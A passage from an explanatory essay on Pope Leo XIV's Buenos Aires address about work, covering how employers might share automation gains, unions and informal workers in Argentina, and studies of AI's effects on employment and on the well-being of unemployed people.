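An insurer in Rosario, for example, might employ 60 claims clerks at $20,000 a year each. New software can do 40% of their work, equivalent to 24 jobs. Cutting those jobs would save $480,000 a year, or $400,000 after paying for the software. If the company considers only profit, it will dismiss 24 people as soon as the software works.

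An employer who accepted Leo's standard would first ask what else the clerks could do, who among them would struggle to find another job, and whether customers with unusual claims would still reach someone who could help. She could then introduce the software over two years. If 10% of the clerks leave each year, she could cut about 11 posts without dismissing anyone. She could retrain eight more clerks to sell policies to small businesses. That would leave 41 people to do the work of 36, and she could cut their week from 40 hours to about 35 on the same pay.

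After the two years, the five extra clerks cost her $100,000 a year. The eight in sales cost $160,000 and may earn back all of that or none of it. She keeps between $140,000 and $300,000 of the $400,000 annual gain, and the staff receive much of the rest as wages and free time. She also has to pay for the training and wait for some of the savings. Leo never said how an employer should divide such a gain, but this division includes retraining, slower introduction and sharing, and nobody loses a job against their will.

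Employers also need to check whether the software does the work. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told 45 customer-service staff that their jobs were redundant because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union told the national workplace tribunal that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff choose whether to keep them, move to other roles or leave.

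Introducing the software over two years would probably have revealed the mistake before anyone received a redundancy letter. But voice software has improved a lot since 2025, and a bank that repeated the experiment might find it could manage without the 45 workers. The case for caution would then rest on what the bank owed its staff.

IKEA's largest franchisee, Ingka Group, had gone further with retraining. By 2023 a chatbot was handling 47% of customers' queries to its call centres, and the company had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021. Sales of products and services through its remote design channel reached €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year. Ingka had a new service to sell that its staff could learn to provide, which many companies do not have.

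### Losing to competitors

The main objection to this is that a generous employer may go out of business. A rival insurer that dismisses its 24 clerks keeps the whole $400,000 a year and can use it to charge less. If customers move to the rival, the generous insurer may have to dismiss all 60.

Research on industrial robots partly supports the objection. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, covers 55,390 French manufacturers, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters became more productive and hired more people, while their competitors lost jobs. Companies that were already growing may have been the most likely to buy robots, so the robots may not explain the whole difference. Still, an employer who refuses to automate at all is probably putting her staff's jobs at risk.

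But total employment in the industries fell. A manufacturer who says he automated to protect jobs may be right about his own factory, even though his decision eliminated more jobs at other companies than it saved at his.

Leo did not ask employers to refuse automation. He told the industrialists in 2025 that he wanted industry to be "innovative, competitive and, above all, humane". The insurer in Rosario uses the same software as its rival and differs only in how it treats the clerks. That difference costs it between $100,000 and $260,000 a year, which is less than 1% of revenue if its annual revenue is $30 million. Under Argentina's traditional severance rule of a month's pay per year of service, the rival would pay about $320,000 to dismiss 24 clerks with eight years each. The compensation fund in Milei's labour reform spreads that cost out, which makes quick dismissals easier to afford.

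This reply works less well for a call-centre contractor. Wages are most of its costs, and its clients can switch to a supplier in another country over a price difference of a few per cent. Its owner may have no way to keep everyone. She could dismiss some people to save the others' jobs without making profit her only criterion, provided she had seriously considered the alternatives and helped those who had to leave.

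Common rules can help when competition puts decent employers at a disadvantage. In *Capital*, Karl Marx records that 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood, asked for a law in 1863 because competition prevented them from limiting children's working hours on their own. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the next year. Insurers could likewise agree with the union on a notice period for automation, or Congress could require one, and no company would lose business by observing it. A national rule would not bind a call centre in Manila, though, so the contractor's problem would remain.

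Leo XIV did not answer the objection in the address. Diario Lateral's *León XIV y una defensa encendida de la doctrina social* (2026) reports that he recalled Leo XIII's wish for a proper balance between the principles of economics, employers' views and the needs of workers and their families. This was the closest he came to an answer, and he left employers to find that balance.

### The response from employers

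Business publications emphasized different parts of the speech. Punto Biz listed job creation first in its summary and the social function of capital second. iProfesional reported that the Pope had criticized companies that put profits first.

Punto Biz names 18 business figures who attended, including Víctor Valle, president of ACDE, the association Shaw founded. It quotes none of them on the address. They had little to object to in public, since Leo had defended private property, praised their willingness to take risks, and asked for nothing they would have to budget for next year.

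The Argentine Industrial Union, which organises the conference that received the 2025 message, had already made a version of the competition argument. As imports grew during 2025, its president, Martín Rappallini, repeatedly asked the government to "level the playing field" by reducing taxes and other local costs. A manufacturer who shares that view can agree with everything Leo said about Shaw and still reply that he can't afford retraining until his taxes come down.

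## What he said of unions and workers outside formal jobs

Leo XIV praised unions conditionally, as he had employers. In the Spanish that El Pregonero quotes, he called them "indispensable institutions" when they defend people who have no voice and resist the commodification of labour, which means treating work as something to buy at the lowest price. He asked them to look constantly to the "existential peripheries", Francis's phrase for the places where people suffer and are forgotten. He said unions should build bridges to workers in insecure jobs, informal workers and people shut out of the formal system altogether.

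By that standard, a bank workers' union that wins a pay rise for its members but ignores the subcontracted guards at the door has not earned the praise. Earlier popes had said much the same. In *Laborem exercens*, John Paul II called unions an indispensable element of social life but warned them against group egoism. In 2017 Francis told an Italian union confederation that a union fails if it protects only people who already have jobs or pensions.

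### Why unions struggle to reach informal workers

The CGT may agree with all this but still find it hard to do, because Argentine law builds unions around employees. The decree that implements the 1988 union law defines a worker as someone who works for a person entitled to direct them. Nobody has that right over a waste picker who sells cardboard to a scrap dealer. The labour ministry gives the most representative union in each trade the sole right to negotiate for that trade, but informal workers often have nobody to negotiate with.

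Money is another obstacle. Employers deduct union dues from wages, and the health funds that unions run depend on payroll contributions. A bricklayer whose boss pays him in cash contributes to neither, so a union that gave him a lawyer and a doctor would be spending other members' money. Some members may also see him as a rival who does their job for less. In Buenos Aires, rubbish truck crews belong to the powerful truckers' union, and waste pickers live off some of the same rubbish.

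Other Argentine organisations are open to people without formal jobs. Unions critical of the CGT founded the CTA, a confederation, in the early 1990s. It lets individuals join directly, including the unemployed. Informal workers set up their own body in 2011. The labour ministry recognised it as their representative in 2015 but did not give it a union's bargaining rights. Its successor, UTEP (Unión de Trabajadores y Trabajadoras de la Economía Popular), was formed in 2019 and said then that it wanted to join the CGT.

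The bridge the Pope asked for has worked at least once. In November 2016 the CGT and the popular movements marched together on Congress, which passed a social emergency law the next month. The law created a "complementary social wage" for people in the popular economy, the Argentine term for work that poor people create for themselves. The movements had bargained with the state because these workers had no employer to bargain with. But a later government can undo what is won this way. Milei's government replaced the programme that had absorbed the payment, and in 2024 it froze the amount at 78,000 pesos a month while prices kept rising.

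### How many people work informally

INDEC, Argentina's statistics institute, classed about 43% of workers as informal in the second half of 2025. Its definition covers employees whose employers make no pension contributions for them, self-employed people whose businesses are unregistered, and unpaid workers in family businesses. More than a third of employees and well over half of the self-employed were informal.

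The survey covers 31 urban areas with about 30 million inhabitants, of whom roughly 45% had work. Nearly 6 million of those workers were informal, more than five times the number of unemployed people there. A union movement that represents only registered employees therefore leaves out a large part of the workforce. The survey also misses most of the small farmers the Pope praised, because they live outside the cities.

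Many of the 6 million lay bricks, mend clothes or sell food in the street, and few collect cardboard. Around three in four domestic workers are unregistered, and they are especially hard to organise because a cleaner may have four employers and no colleagues.

### Waste pickers, small farmers and artisans

According to Montiel, in *El legado de Francisco*, Leo described popular movements, the popular economy and informal workers as "living expressions" of an "active subsidiarity" that Francis had defended. He gave *cartoneros*, small farmers and artisans as examples. They organise "from below", he said, to build solutions for their communities. His focus on what they have built differs from officials' tendency to describe such people by what they lack, such as a contract or a pension.

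His praise fits organised workers best. His description matches a cooperative with a sorting shed and an elected president, but not a cleaner with four employers, who is at least as vulnerable. Critics of the movements will dispute his remark that these groups do not wait passively for state aid, since many of their members received the social wage and some leaders built political careers on distributing public money. A fair answer is that people can organise themselves and still need help, and that a waste picker who gets up at four to push a cart is not passive even if half her income comes from a public programme.

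Leo linked these groups to Francis's "three Ts" of land, housing and work, which he called requirements of social justice. Francis had made the three Ts his theme at his first world meeting with popular movements, in Rome in 2014. Leo had spoken about them to the same movements in October 2025, in *Discurso de Su Santidad el Papa León XIV a los participantes* (León XIV, 2025). He told his audience that these were sacred rights worth fighting for, and that he was with them.

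The three demands are closely connected for people who work for themselves. A family that rents its vegetable plot from year to year will not plant fruit trees. A seamstress who works at home loses her workshop if she is evicted, and a waste picker needs somewhere dry to keep cardboard until she has enough to sell. Unlike office workers, for whom housing and work are separate problems, these people may gain as much income from a secure home as from a training course.

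### How a waste pickers' cooperative works

Waste pickers sell cardboard, paper, plastic and metal by weight. Someone who works alone sells small amounts to a local dealer and takes the price the dealer offers. A cooperative can store, sort and bale the material, then sell it by the truckload at a higher price per kilo to a larger buyer or directly to a paper mill.

Suppose a cooperative of 40 people sells 80 tonnes a month at $80 a tonne. It takes in $6,400, spends $1,600 on rent and fuel, and has $4,800 left, or $120 for each member. If the price falls by a quarter, rent and fuel still cost $1,600, so each member's income falls by a third, to $80.

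This is why many cooperatives want cities to pay them for collecting as well, as Buenos Aires does. Waste picking was illegal there until 2002, when a city law recognised it as part of the public cleaning service. That same year Mauricio Macri, then a businessman with political ambitions, described taking rubbish from the street as theft. He later became mayor, and his government put 12 cooperatives in charge of collecting the city's dry recyclables. The city pays their members a monthly sum on top of what they earn from sales, and supplies equipment such as trucks and uniforms. These payments are better understood as fees for a service than as welfare, since the city also pays private companies to collect the rest of its rubbish.

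Elsewhere, waste pickers depend on what their town council has agreed to, and some have no agreement. Verónica San Martín's complaint to the Pope about confiscated carts shows how little this can protect them.

Under a national statute of 1973, a worker cooperative is a company owned by its members, who elect its officers and divide the surplus according to the work each has done. Members are not employees, so they have no right to a minimum wage or severance pay. Most pay tax as self-employed workers, and those on low incomes can use a cheaper category that includes health cover and pension contributions. Some employers have set up sham cooperatives to avoid hiring employees, and a 2004 law lets labour inspectors look for them.

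A member who is up to date with those contributions may not count as informal in INDEC's figures, even though her work pushing a cart has not changed. Her status also depends on the cooperative's paperwork. In 2024 the national government suspended thousands of cooperatives that it said had not filed the required documents.

### Housework and care

The Pope also thanked people who work without pay. *Eso que llaman amor* (Prieto, 2026), an article on the Argentine feminist site LatFem, quotes his reference to the "discreet and self-sacrificing work" of running a home. Citing INDEC, Prieto reports that Argentines spend about 127 million hours a day on unpaid domestic and care work, and that women do 96 million of them, or three-quarters. This work would be worth 19.5% of gross domestic product if it were paid, compared with 13.1% for manufacturing. Unlike the number of hours, the percentage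 depends on the wage that statisticians assign to an hour of cooking or childcare.

Leo attached no request to this recognition, whereas John Paul II, in *Laborem exercens* (1981), asked for wages high enough to support a family, or for allowances and grants to mothers who stay at home. Many feminists would reject that solution because it assumes the mother is the one at home. Prieto notes that Leo went further in Lima, at the end of the journey, where he spoke of inequality in housework and criticised a "machista mentality". She welcomes this, but asks what follows inside the church if housework is work and nobody is exempt from caring for others.

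### What AI could mean for informal workers

Leo warned that AI could put jobs at risk, but a waste picker has no formal job to lose. A year earlier, he had told the popular movements that people who talk of "new things" usually speak from the centre and mean AI or robotics, and that he wanted to start from the periphery instead. He did not take that approach to AI in Buenos Aires, so his listeners had to work out for themselves what the warning meant for informal workers.

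AI can do some informal work directly, but probably not most of it, because a model that drafts letters cannot do physical tasks such as carrying bricks or bathing a child. In *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), Paweł Gmyrek, Hernan Winkler and Santiago Garganta estimated that generative AI could affect between 26% and 38% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean. These jobs were more often urban, formal and well paid.

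The main exceptions are people who sell work they do on a computer without registering it, such as a translator in Córdoba whose clients abroad pay her through a website. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, 2024) found that after ChatGPT launched, Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations won about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the effect today could be much larger.

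Waste sorting is another exception. Companies already sell machines that recognise and pick out bottles and cartons on a conveyor belt. These machines would struggle to pay for themselves in a shed where people earn very little, and they cannot collect bags from doorways. The greater threat to a cooperative is that the city might give its recyclables to a company with an automated plant. There seems to be no study of how these machines have affected waste pickers' incomes.

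Informal workers can also lose customers when AI takes other people's jobs. A woman who sells *empanadas* outside a call centre depends on the wages of its staff. Enrico Moretti's *Local Multipliers* (2010) estimated that each new manufacturing job in an American city created 1.6 jobs in local services, and each lost job may eliminate a similar number. But Moretti didn't study AI or informal work, and any claim that AI has reduced the earnings of street vendors or cleaners is still a guess.

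There is better evidence on workers who turn to informal jobs after machines replace them in formal ones, although it concerns robots rather than AI. In *The Impact of Robots in Latin America* (2023), Irene Brambilla and colleagues compared districts of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico between 2004 and 2016. Districts more exposed to robots fared worse on unemployment and informality. AI could plausibly have the same effect, because few Argentines can afford to stay unemployed for long. Those who turned to informal work would then compete with people already doing it. After the economic collapse of 2001, thousands of people who had lost their jobs began collecting cardboard in Buenos Aires. The supply of cardboard does not grow with the number of collectors, so each one's share shrinks. However, a laid-off payroll clerk is more likely to drive for an app than to collect cardboard, and nobody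 yet knows what work Argentines displaced by AI are turning to.

Software already manages those drivers. Reuben Binns and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). After Uber introduced an algorithm that sets fares and pay separately for each trip, many drivers earned less per hour, and the company's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. In Argentina, Javier Madariaga and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 1% of employed people worked through platforms, but that figure is now well out of date. The Pope's sentence about algorithms and discernment applies more directly to management by software than to any other way AI could affect informal workers.

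### How the unions and movements responded

In September, before Leo travelled, CGT leaders raised AI's effect on employment with him and told him he would find "a country with much sadness", according to *CGT expuso ante el Papa León XIV la crisis social de Argentina* (Ocaranza, 2026). He had already been writing about AI and jobs for months, so they probably did not give him the idea of speaking about them.

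Union leaders from rival factions were equally enthusiastic about the address, and El Retrato de Hoy's *Nos sentimos representados* ("We feel represented", 2026) took its headline from them. The CTA-T, one of the confederations the CTA later split into, put the words about an indispensable institution in the title of its statement. Montiel reports that members of the popular movements celebrated inside and outside the university.

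The CGT published a longer response on 10 November. Perfil's *La CGT respaldó el mensaje de León XIV y señaló siete coincidencias* (2026) reports that the confederation found seven points of agreement with the Pope, including social justice and the role of unions in democracy. The CGT asked for workers and their representatives to have a say when companies adopt AI, a more specific request than any Leo made in the address. It also proposed talks between unions, employers and the government to create formal jobs, restore the purchasing power of wages and train workers for new technology.

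The CGT's response addresses the Pope's praise more fully than his criticism. Perfil reports no plan to recruit informal workers or to share the unions' services with them. The CGT instead proposes creating formal jobs for them, which most would welcome. But registered private employment has been falling, and someone who waits ten years for a formal job needs representation in the meantime. A say over AI in the workplace does not help her either, because no employer is introducing it where she works.

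The enthusiasm did not lead to a confrontation with Milei either. *El mensaje del Papa revitalizó a la CGT, pero no hay paro* (Longy, 2026) reported the day after the address that the Pope's message had revived the CGT but that no strike was in sight.

A smaller group went further on 16 November, when Cristian Jerónimo of the CGT and Alejandro Gramajo of UTEP signed a joint document with academics and business figures, including Alejandro Gorodisch of the pharmacy chain Farmacity. Perfil's *Movimientos populares, sindicalistas y académicos llamaron a transformar el mensaje* (2026) reports that they called for practical cooperation and gave the example of CUIDARnos, a platform for the care of elderly people. UTEP leaders, carers' cooperatives and businesspeople started it a little over a year ago. It aims to give carers better pay, more rights and a route into registered work, and to send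 families a replacement when a carer is ill. Its organisers plan to add AI tools.

CUIDARnos could give carers influence over the software that manages them, which most delivery riders lack. That will depend on whether the cooperatives help decide how the software assigns shifts, handles complaints and removes people from the platform.

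## The evidence on AI and jobs

In Buenos Aires, Leo XIV claimed only that AI and unregulated automation *can* put many jobs at risk. The French and Latin American studies of robots support that claim for older kinds of automation. AI's effect on jobs is harder to judge because chatbots reached the public only in November 2022 and most studies describe models that companies have since replaced.

People who argue about AI and jobs often confuse exposure, displacement and net employment. A job is exposed if AI could do, or help with, a good part of its tasks. A worker is displaced when her employer no longer needs her for that work and lets her go. Net employment is the total number of jobs after counting both gains and losses. Suppose a translation agency has ten translators, all in exposed jobs. If it dismisses four because it no longer needs them, they have been displaced. If its lower prices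 then bring in so much work that it hires five editors, its net employment has risen by one, but the four translators may still be out of work.

Displacement figures also exclude young people who are never hired, such as a translator an agency would once have taken on. Most of the evidence of harm so far concerns this group.

### How many jobs are exposed

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, publishes the broadest estimates. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), an ILO working paper, covers 135 countries with 67% of the world's employment. It uses an index that scores nearly 30,000 tasks by how far generative AI could automate them. The scores are based on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and AI models. The index sorts exposed occupations into four levels. AI could take over some tasks at the two lower levels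 while people keep the rest, but it could do more of the job at the two higher levels, which makes automation more likely there.

About 17% of jobs worldwide are at the lower levels of exposure to generative AI and 8% are at the higher ones. When it launched the index in May 2025, the ILO said in *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* that it expected AI to change most of these jobs rather than replace them. The ILO estimated that 34% of jobs are exposed in high-income countries and 25% in upper-middle-income countries, the group that includes Argentina. In that group, about 10% of working women and 6% of working men have jobs at the higher levels, partly because women do much of the clerical work.

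The World Bank's *Quantifying the Jobs Potential of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) estimates that 30% to 40% of jobs in the region are exposed to AI in some way. Only 2% to 5% are at risk of automation, while 8% to 12% could become more productive. The news site ALnavío, in *La inteligencia artificial podría afectar buena parte de los empleos*, reports that a 2024 study by the ILO and the World Bank put the exposed share at 37% in Brazil and Chile but did not include Argentina in the comparison. Argentina was probably left out because its household survey covers only cities, where more people do office work.

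These estimates may be too high for poorer countries. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that people in developing economies do less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich ones. For example, an accountant who spends half her day carrying forms between offices has fewer tasks that AI could take over.

They also found that workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access already, while many of those it could help do not. The World Bank estimates that up to 17 million jobs in Latin America are held by workers who could benefit from AI but lack that access. A poor country could therefore lose clerical jobs before its shopkeepers and technicians gain much from AI.

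### From exposed jobs to lost jobs

In *Impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial generativa en el empleo asalariado registrado*, the Argentine government calculated what share of each occupation's tasks a language model could automate, and found that 54% of formal private jobs were exposed. The presentation *IA, empleo y habilidades en Argentina*, published by RIAL, a network of labour ministries in the Americas, puts this at about 3 million jobs, in occupations where AI could automate at least half the tasks.

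RIAL calls the figure a theoretical ceiling because it assumes that every employer adopts AI wherever technically possible, regardless of cost, union opposition or regulation. But the index scores tasks by what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do. Today's models are much more capable, so the figure is no longer a ceiling on what AI can do.

Exposure is a poor guide to who will lose their job. The index rates 99% of managers but only 6% of unskilled workers as highly exposed, yet few people expect companies to dismiss managers first. RIAL says that AI would assist 71% of jobs and could completely replace 22%, mostly administrative posts.

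The three million exposed jobs are 54% of about 5.5 million formal private jobs. If the 22% refers to all 5.5 million, AI could fully replace about 1.2 million jobs. If it refers only to the exposed jobs, the number is 660,000. Neither figure is a forecast of job losses. The table starts from 1.2 million and adds two sets of assumptions about the next five years, both invented for illustration.

| Step | Mild assumptions | Severe assumptions |
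|---|---|---|
| Jobs AI could fully replace | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Jobs at employers that adopt it for this work | 40%, or 480,000 | 90%, or 1,080,000 |
| Posts those employers then eliminate | 50%, or 240,000 | 90%, or 972,000 |
| New jobs that result from AI | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Net loss | 90,000 | 922,000 |

The same exposure estimate can lead to a projected loss of 90,000 jobs or ten times as many, depending on how quickly employers adopt AI, whether they retrain people or cut posts, and how much new work lower costs create. Converting the 54% directly into three million lost jobs assumes that every exposed job will go and that AI will create none.

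The table doesn't show how many people would be dismissed either. If a company cuts 100 jobs by not replacing people who retire, it dismisses nobody, but jobseekers have 100 fewer jobs to apply for.

### Fewer openings for young people

Researchers use payrolls, tax records and household surveys to study what has already happened to jobs. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

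The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study reports this as a gap of 19%, because for every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others by the end, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

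Employment of young workers fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, rather than because they dismissed more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. More experienced workers saw no comparable decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and some of the differences began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, which they trace mainly to education, health care and public administration in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). But the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when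 they leave out technology companies.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026) reached a similar result using different data, from the US government's monthly household survey up to June 2026. It scored how much of each occupation AI could do at successive stages, from before chatbots to AI agents. Occupations whose scores rose more did not lose jobs overall, but they lost about 8% of their workers under 30 for each 12-point rise on a 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job.

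Most of that decline came from office and customer service work, and it was concentrated among young people without a degree. Programming jobs, which get most of the attention, contributed little. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, which again suggests that fewer were entering them. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time posts in the same occupations. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern.

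The evidence from Sweden is weaker. *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, from Örebro University, reports that the fall in Swedish job advertisements was mainly due to a weak economy. But it also reports a drop in young people's employment that seemed to be partly due to AI, especially in software development and customer service.

### Studies that found little effect

The best evidence against an AI effect comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, workers who used chatbots earned and worked about the same as similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out an average effect larger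 than 2%.

They did find that young people's employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut young workers any more than other workplaces had. If AI had caused the decline, one would expect a larger decline where people used AI most.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the American payroll analysis using Finnish tax records covering about 1.3 million private-sector employees each month through September 2025. Employment of people in their late twenties had fallen slightly, but by about as much in the jobs least exposed to AI as in the most exposed.

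| Study | Country and data | Data end | Young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | United States, payrolls | June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers |
| Dominski and colleagues | United States, household survey | June 2026 | About 8% fewer per 12 points of added exposure |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, survey and official records | December 2024 | Fewer, but not because of employers that adopted AI |
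| Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Finland, tax records | September 2025 | No clear difference by exposure |

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Both American studies found larger effects in later data. Dominski and colleagues estimated a decline of 3% to 5% over three-year periods ending in 2025, and about 8% over those ending in 2026. The Danish records stop before companies used AI agents much, so a study of Danish data from 2026 might also find something different.

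The studies also differ in what they compare. The American ones compare occupations that AI could affect with those it could not, whether or not a particular employer uses it. The Danish one compares workplaces that encourage AI use with workplaces that don't, which is a more direct test but can miss indirect effects. For example, an accountancy firm without AI might stop hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer soon, or because it is losing clients to a firm that has AI.

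How researchers define adoption also matters. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe an American study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, who counted companies as adopters if they advertised jobs integrating AI into the business. Junior employment at those companies fell by 9% to 10% relative to other companies. A company that hires staff to build AI into its operations is probably changing more than one that lets its clerks use a chatbot.

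Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies began to shrink just as ChatGPT appeared. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that the fall in jobs exposed to AI is hard to interpret on its own if such shocks explain part of it. Some economists blame the fall on remote work, which is common in the same occupations. Dominski and colleagues found that remote work could account for at most half of the decline among young workers.

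The Nordic countries' better results would support the Pope's argument if regulation explained them, but none of these studies compares regulated with unregulated AI. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that Finland's institutions and policies helped. Humlum and Vestergaard note that hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States, so strict dismissal rules cannot explain the Danish result.

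AI has probably begun to shut young Americans out of some entry-level jobs without yet reducing total employment. Leo's use of "can" is therefore well supported, but a claim that AI has already destroyed a large share of jobs would not be.

### Programmers who write more code

Programmers adopted AI early, so software development may show what comes next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company gave its staff AI tools without usage limits and roughly reached the goal in the tenth month.

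Each reviewer's load doubled, and automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. The people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment, which put them in much the same position as a manager who signs a list of dismissals after ten minutes. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, however, so quality had not obviously suffered.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to see whether more code leads to more software. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the versions people can install. The number of new apps rose sharply in two of the largest app stores, but total use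 of new apps did not increase. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks. People still have to review code, decide what to release and find customers, and AI speeds up those stages less. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well AI output can stand in for human effort, is only 0.25. In a simple model with that elasticity, where code and human effort count equally, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

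Neither study counted jobs, and the results could mean more jobs or fewer. As long as people are the bottleneck, companies have a reason to keep them, or to hire more reviewers. But if customers do not want more software, a company whose programmers work twice as fast may decide it needs fewer of them. AI may also get better at the stages that hold it back now, and the company in He and colleagues' study had already automated much of its reviewing.

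### Why Argentina's losses are not evidence about AI

Registered private employment in Argentina fell under Milei, but AI spread there at the same time as a recession, cheaper imports, a halt to most public works and a change in labour law. Each of these can eliminate jobs on its own, so the fall is not clear evidence for the Pope's warning.

Suppose a television factory in Tierra del Fuego buys AI accounting software and, in the same year, dismisses 40 assembly workers and 10 accounts clerks after import tariffs fall. To blame AI for the clerks' dismissal, one would want to know whether similar factories without the software kept their clerks. If those factories also dismissed about one clerk for every four assembly workers, imports are the better explanation. Repeating that comparison across the country would require records of which employers use AI and of each employee's occupation and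 dates of employment.

In the most relevant Argentine data, RIAL found no evidence of mass displacement by AI. It reports that between November 2022 and December 2024, employment grew by about 7 percentage points more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. This does not show that AI created jobs. Construction, one of the least exposed industries, was hit hard when the government stopped public works, so exposed occupations would have shown stronger relative growth even if nobody in Argentina had used AI.

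One figure in the same presentation, a 25% fall in the number of programming and information technology professionals, does fit the Pope's fears. AI may have contributed, but a stronger peso also made Argentine programmers more expensive for foreign clients in 2024. Some programmers may also have left registered jobs to work for those clients directly.

Azuara and Jaramillo (2025), in *¿Qué trabajos se están creando en América Latina?*, analysed 6.2 million online vacancies in 15 Latin American countries from 2022 to 2025. Postings slowed, but administrative, sales and service jobs continued to dominate demand.

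AI could be harming workers in Argentina even though there is no clear evidence of it. The country's household survey counts anyone who worked at least one hour in the week as employed. CEPA's *Mercado de Trabajo* (2026) argues that work through digital platforms therefore makes unemployment harder to measure. A payroll clerk who loses her job to software still counts as employed if she drives passengers for an app for a few hours that week.

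The effects may also arrive later. Cafferata (2026), in *Estructura productiva, exposición a la IA y resiliencia laboral*, argues that economies that rely more on energy, mining, food and construction could hold up better than the United States while AI is still spreading. This argument is about timing, so Argentina's call centres and accounting departments could still follow the American pattern.

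### What people lose besides pay

Leo also said that taking away someone's work harms their dignity as well as their income. Surveys can't measure dignity, but studies of satisfaction, distress and health mostly support his claim.

One of the first studies was *Marienthal* (1933), in which Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described an Austrian village after its textile mill closed. Poverty explained a lot of the misery they found, but it explains less well why people with whole days free borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. Jahoda later argued that, besides an income, a job gives people structure for the day, contact with others, shared goals, status and regular activity.

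Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies in *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009). On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. Some of the unemployed may have lost their jobs because they were already unwell, but in the studies that followed people over time, distress rose after they lost a job and fell when they found another.

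Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested the effects of work separately from those of income in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), a study of 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They randomly offered some participants paid survey work for about two months, gave others a similar amount of cash without work, and compared both with a third group. The work improved people's mental well-being considerably, while the cash had no clear effect. Two-thirds of those who had worked were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

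This is close to a direct test of the Pope's claim, and the result supports it. But the refugees had almost no other chance to work and little to do all day, so a laid-off clerk in Rosario with a family, friends and a football club might miss her job less than they would.

Finland tested something closer to the payments that technologists propose. In 2017 and 2018 it gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as basic unemployment benefit, with no conditions and no deduction if they found work. In a survey near the end, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for unemployed people on ordinary benefits. Fewer than a third of recipients answered, so the difference may be partly due to who replied. Still, the result suggests that some of the harm of unemployment comes from how the state treats people without jobs, which a government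 can change without creating jobs.

Other people's expectations also cause some of the harm. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they officially retired. They still had no work, but others no longer expected them to have any. This supports Korinek and Juelfs against the Pope, at least for people old enough to retire.

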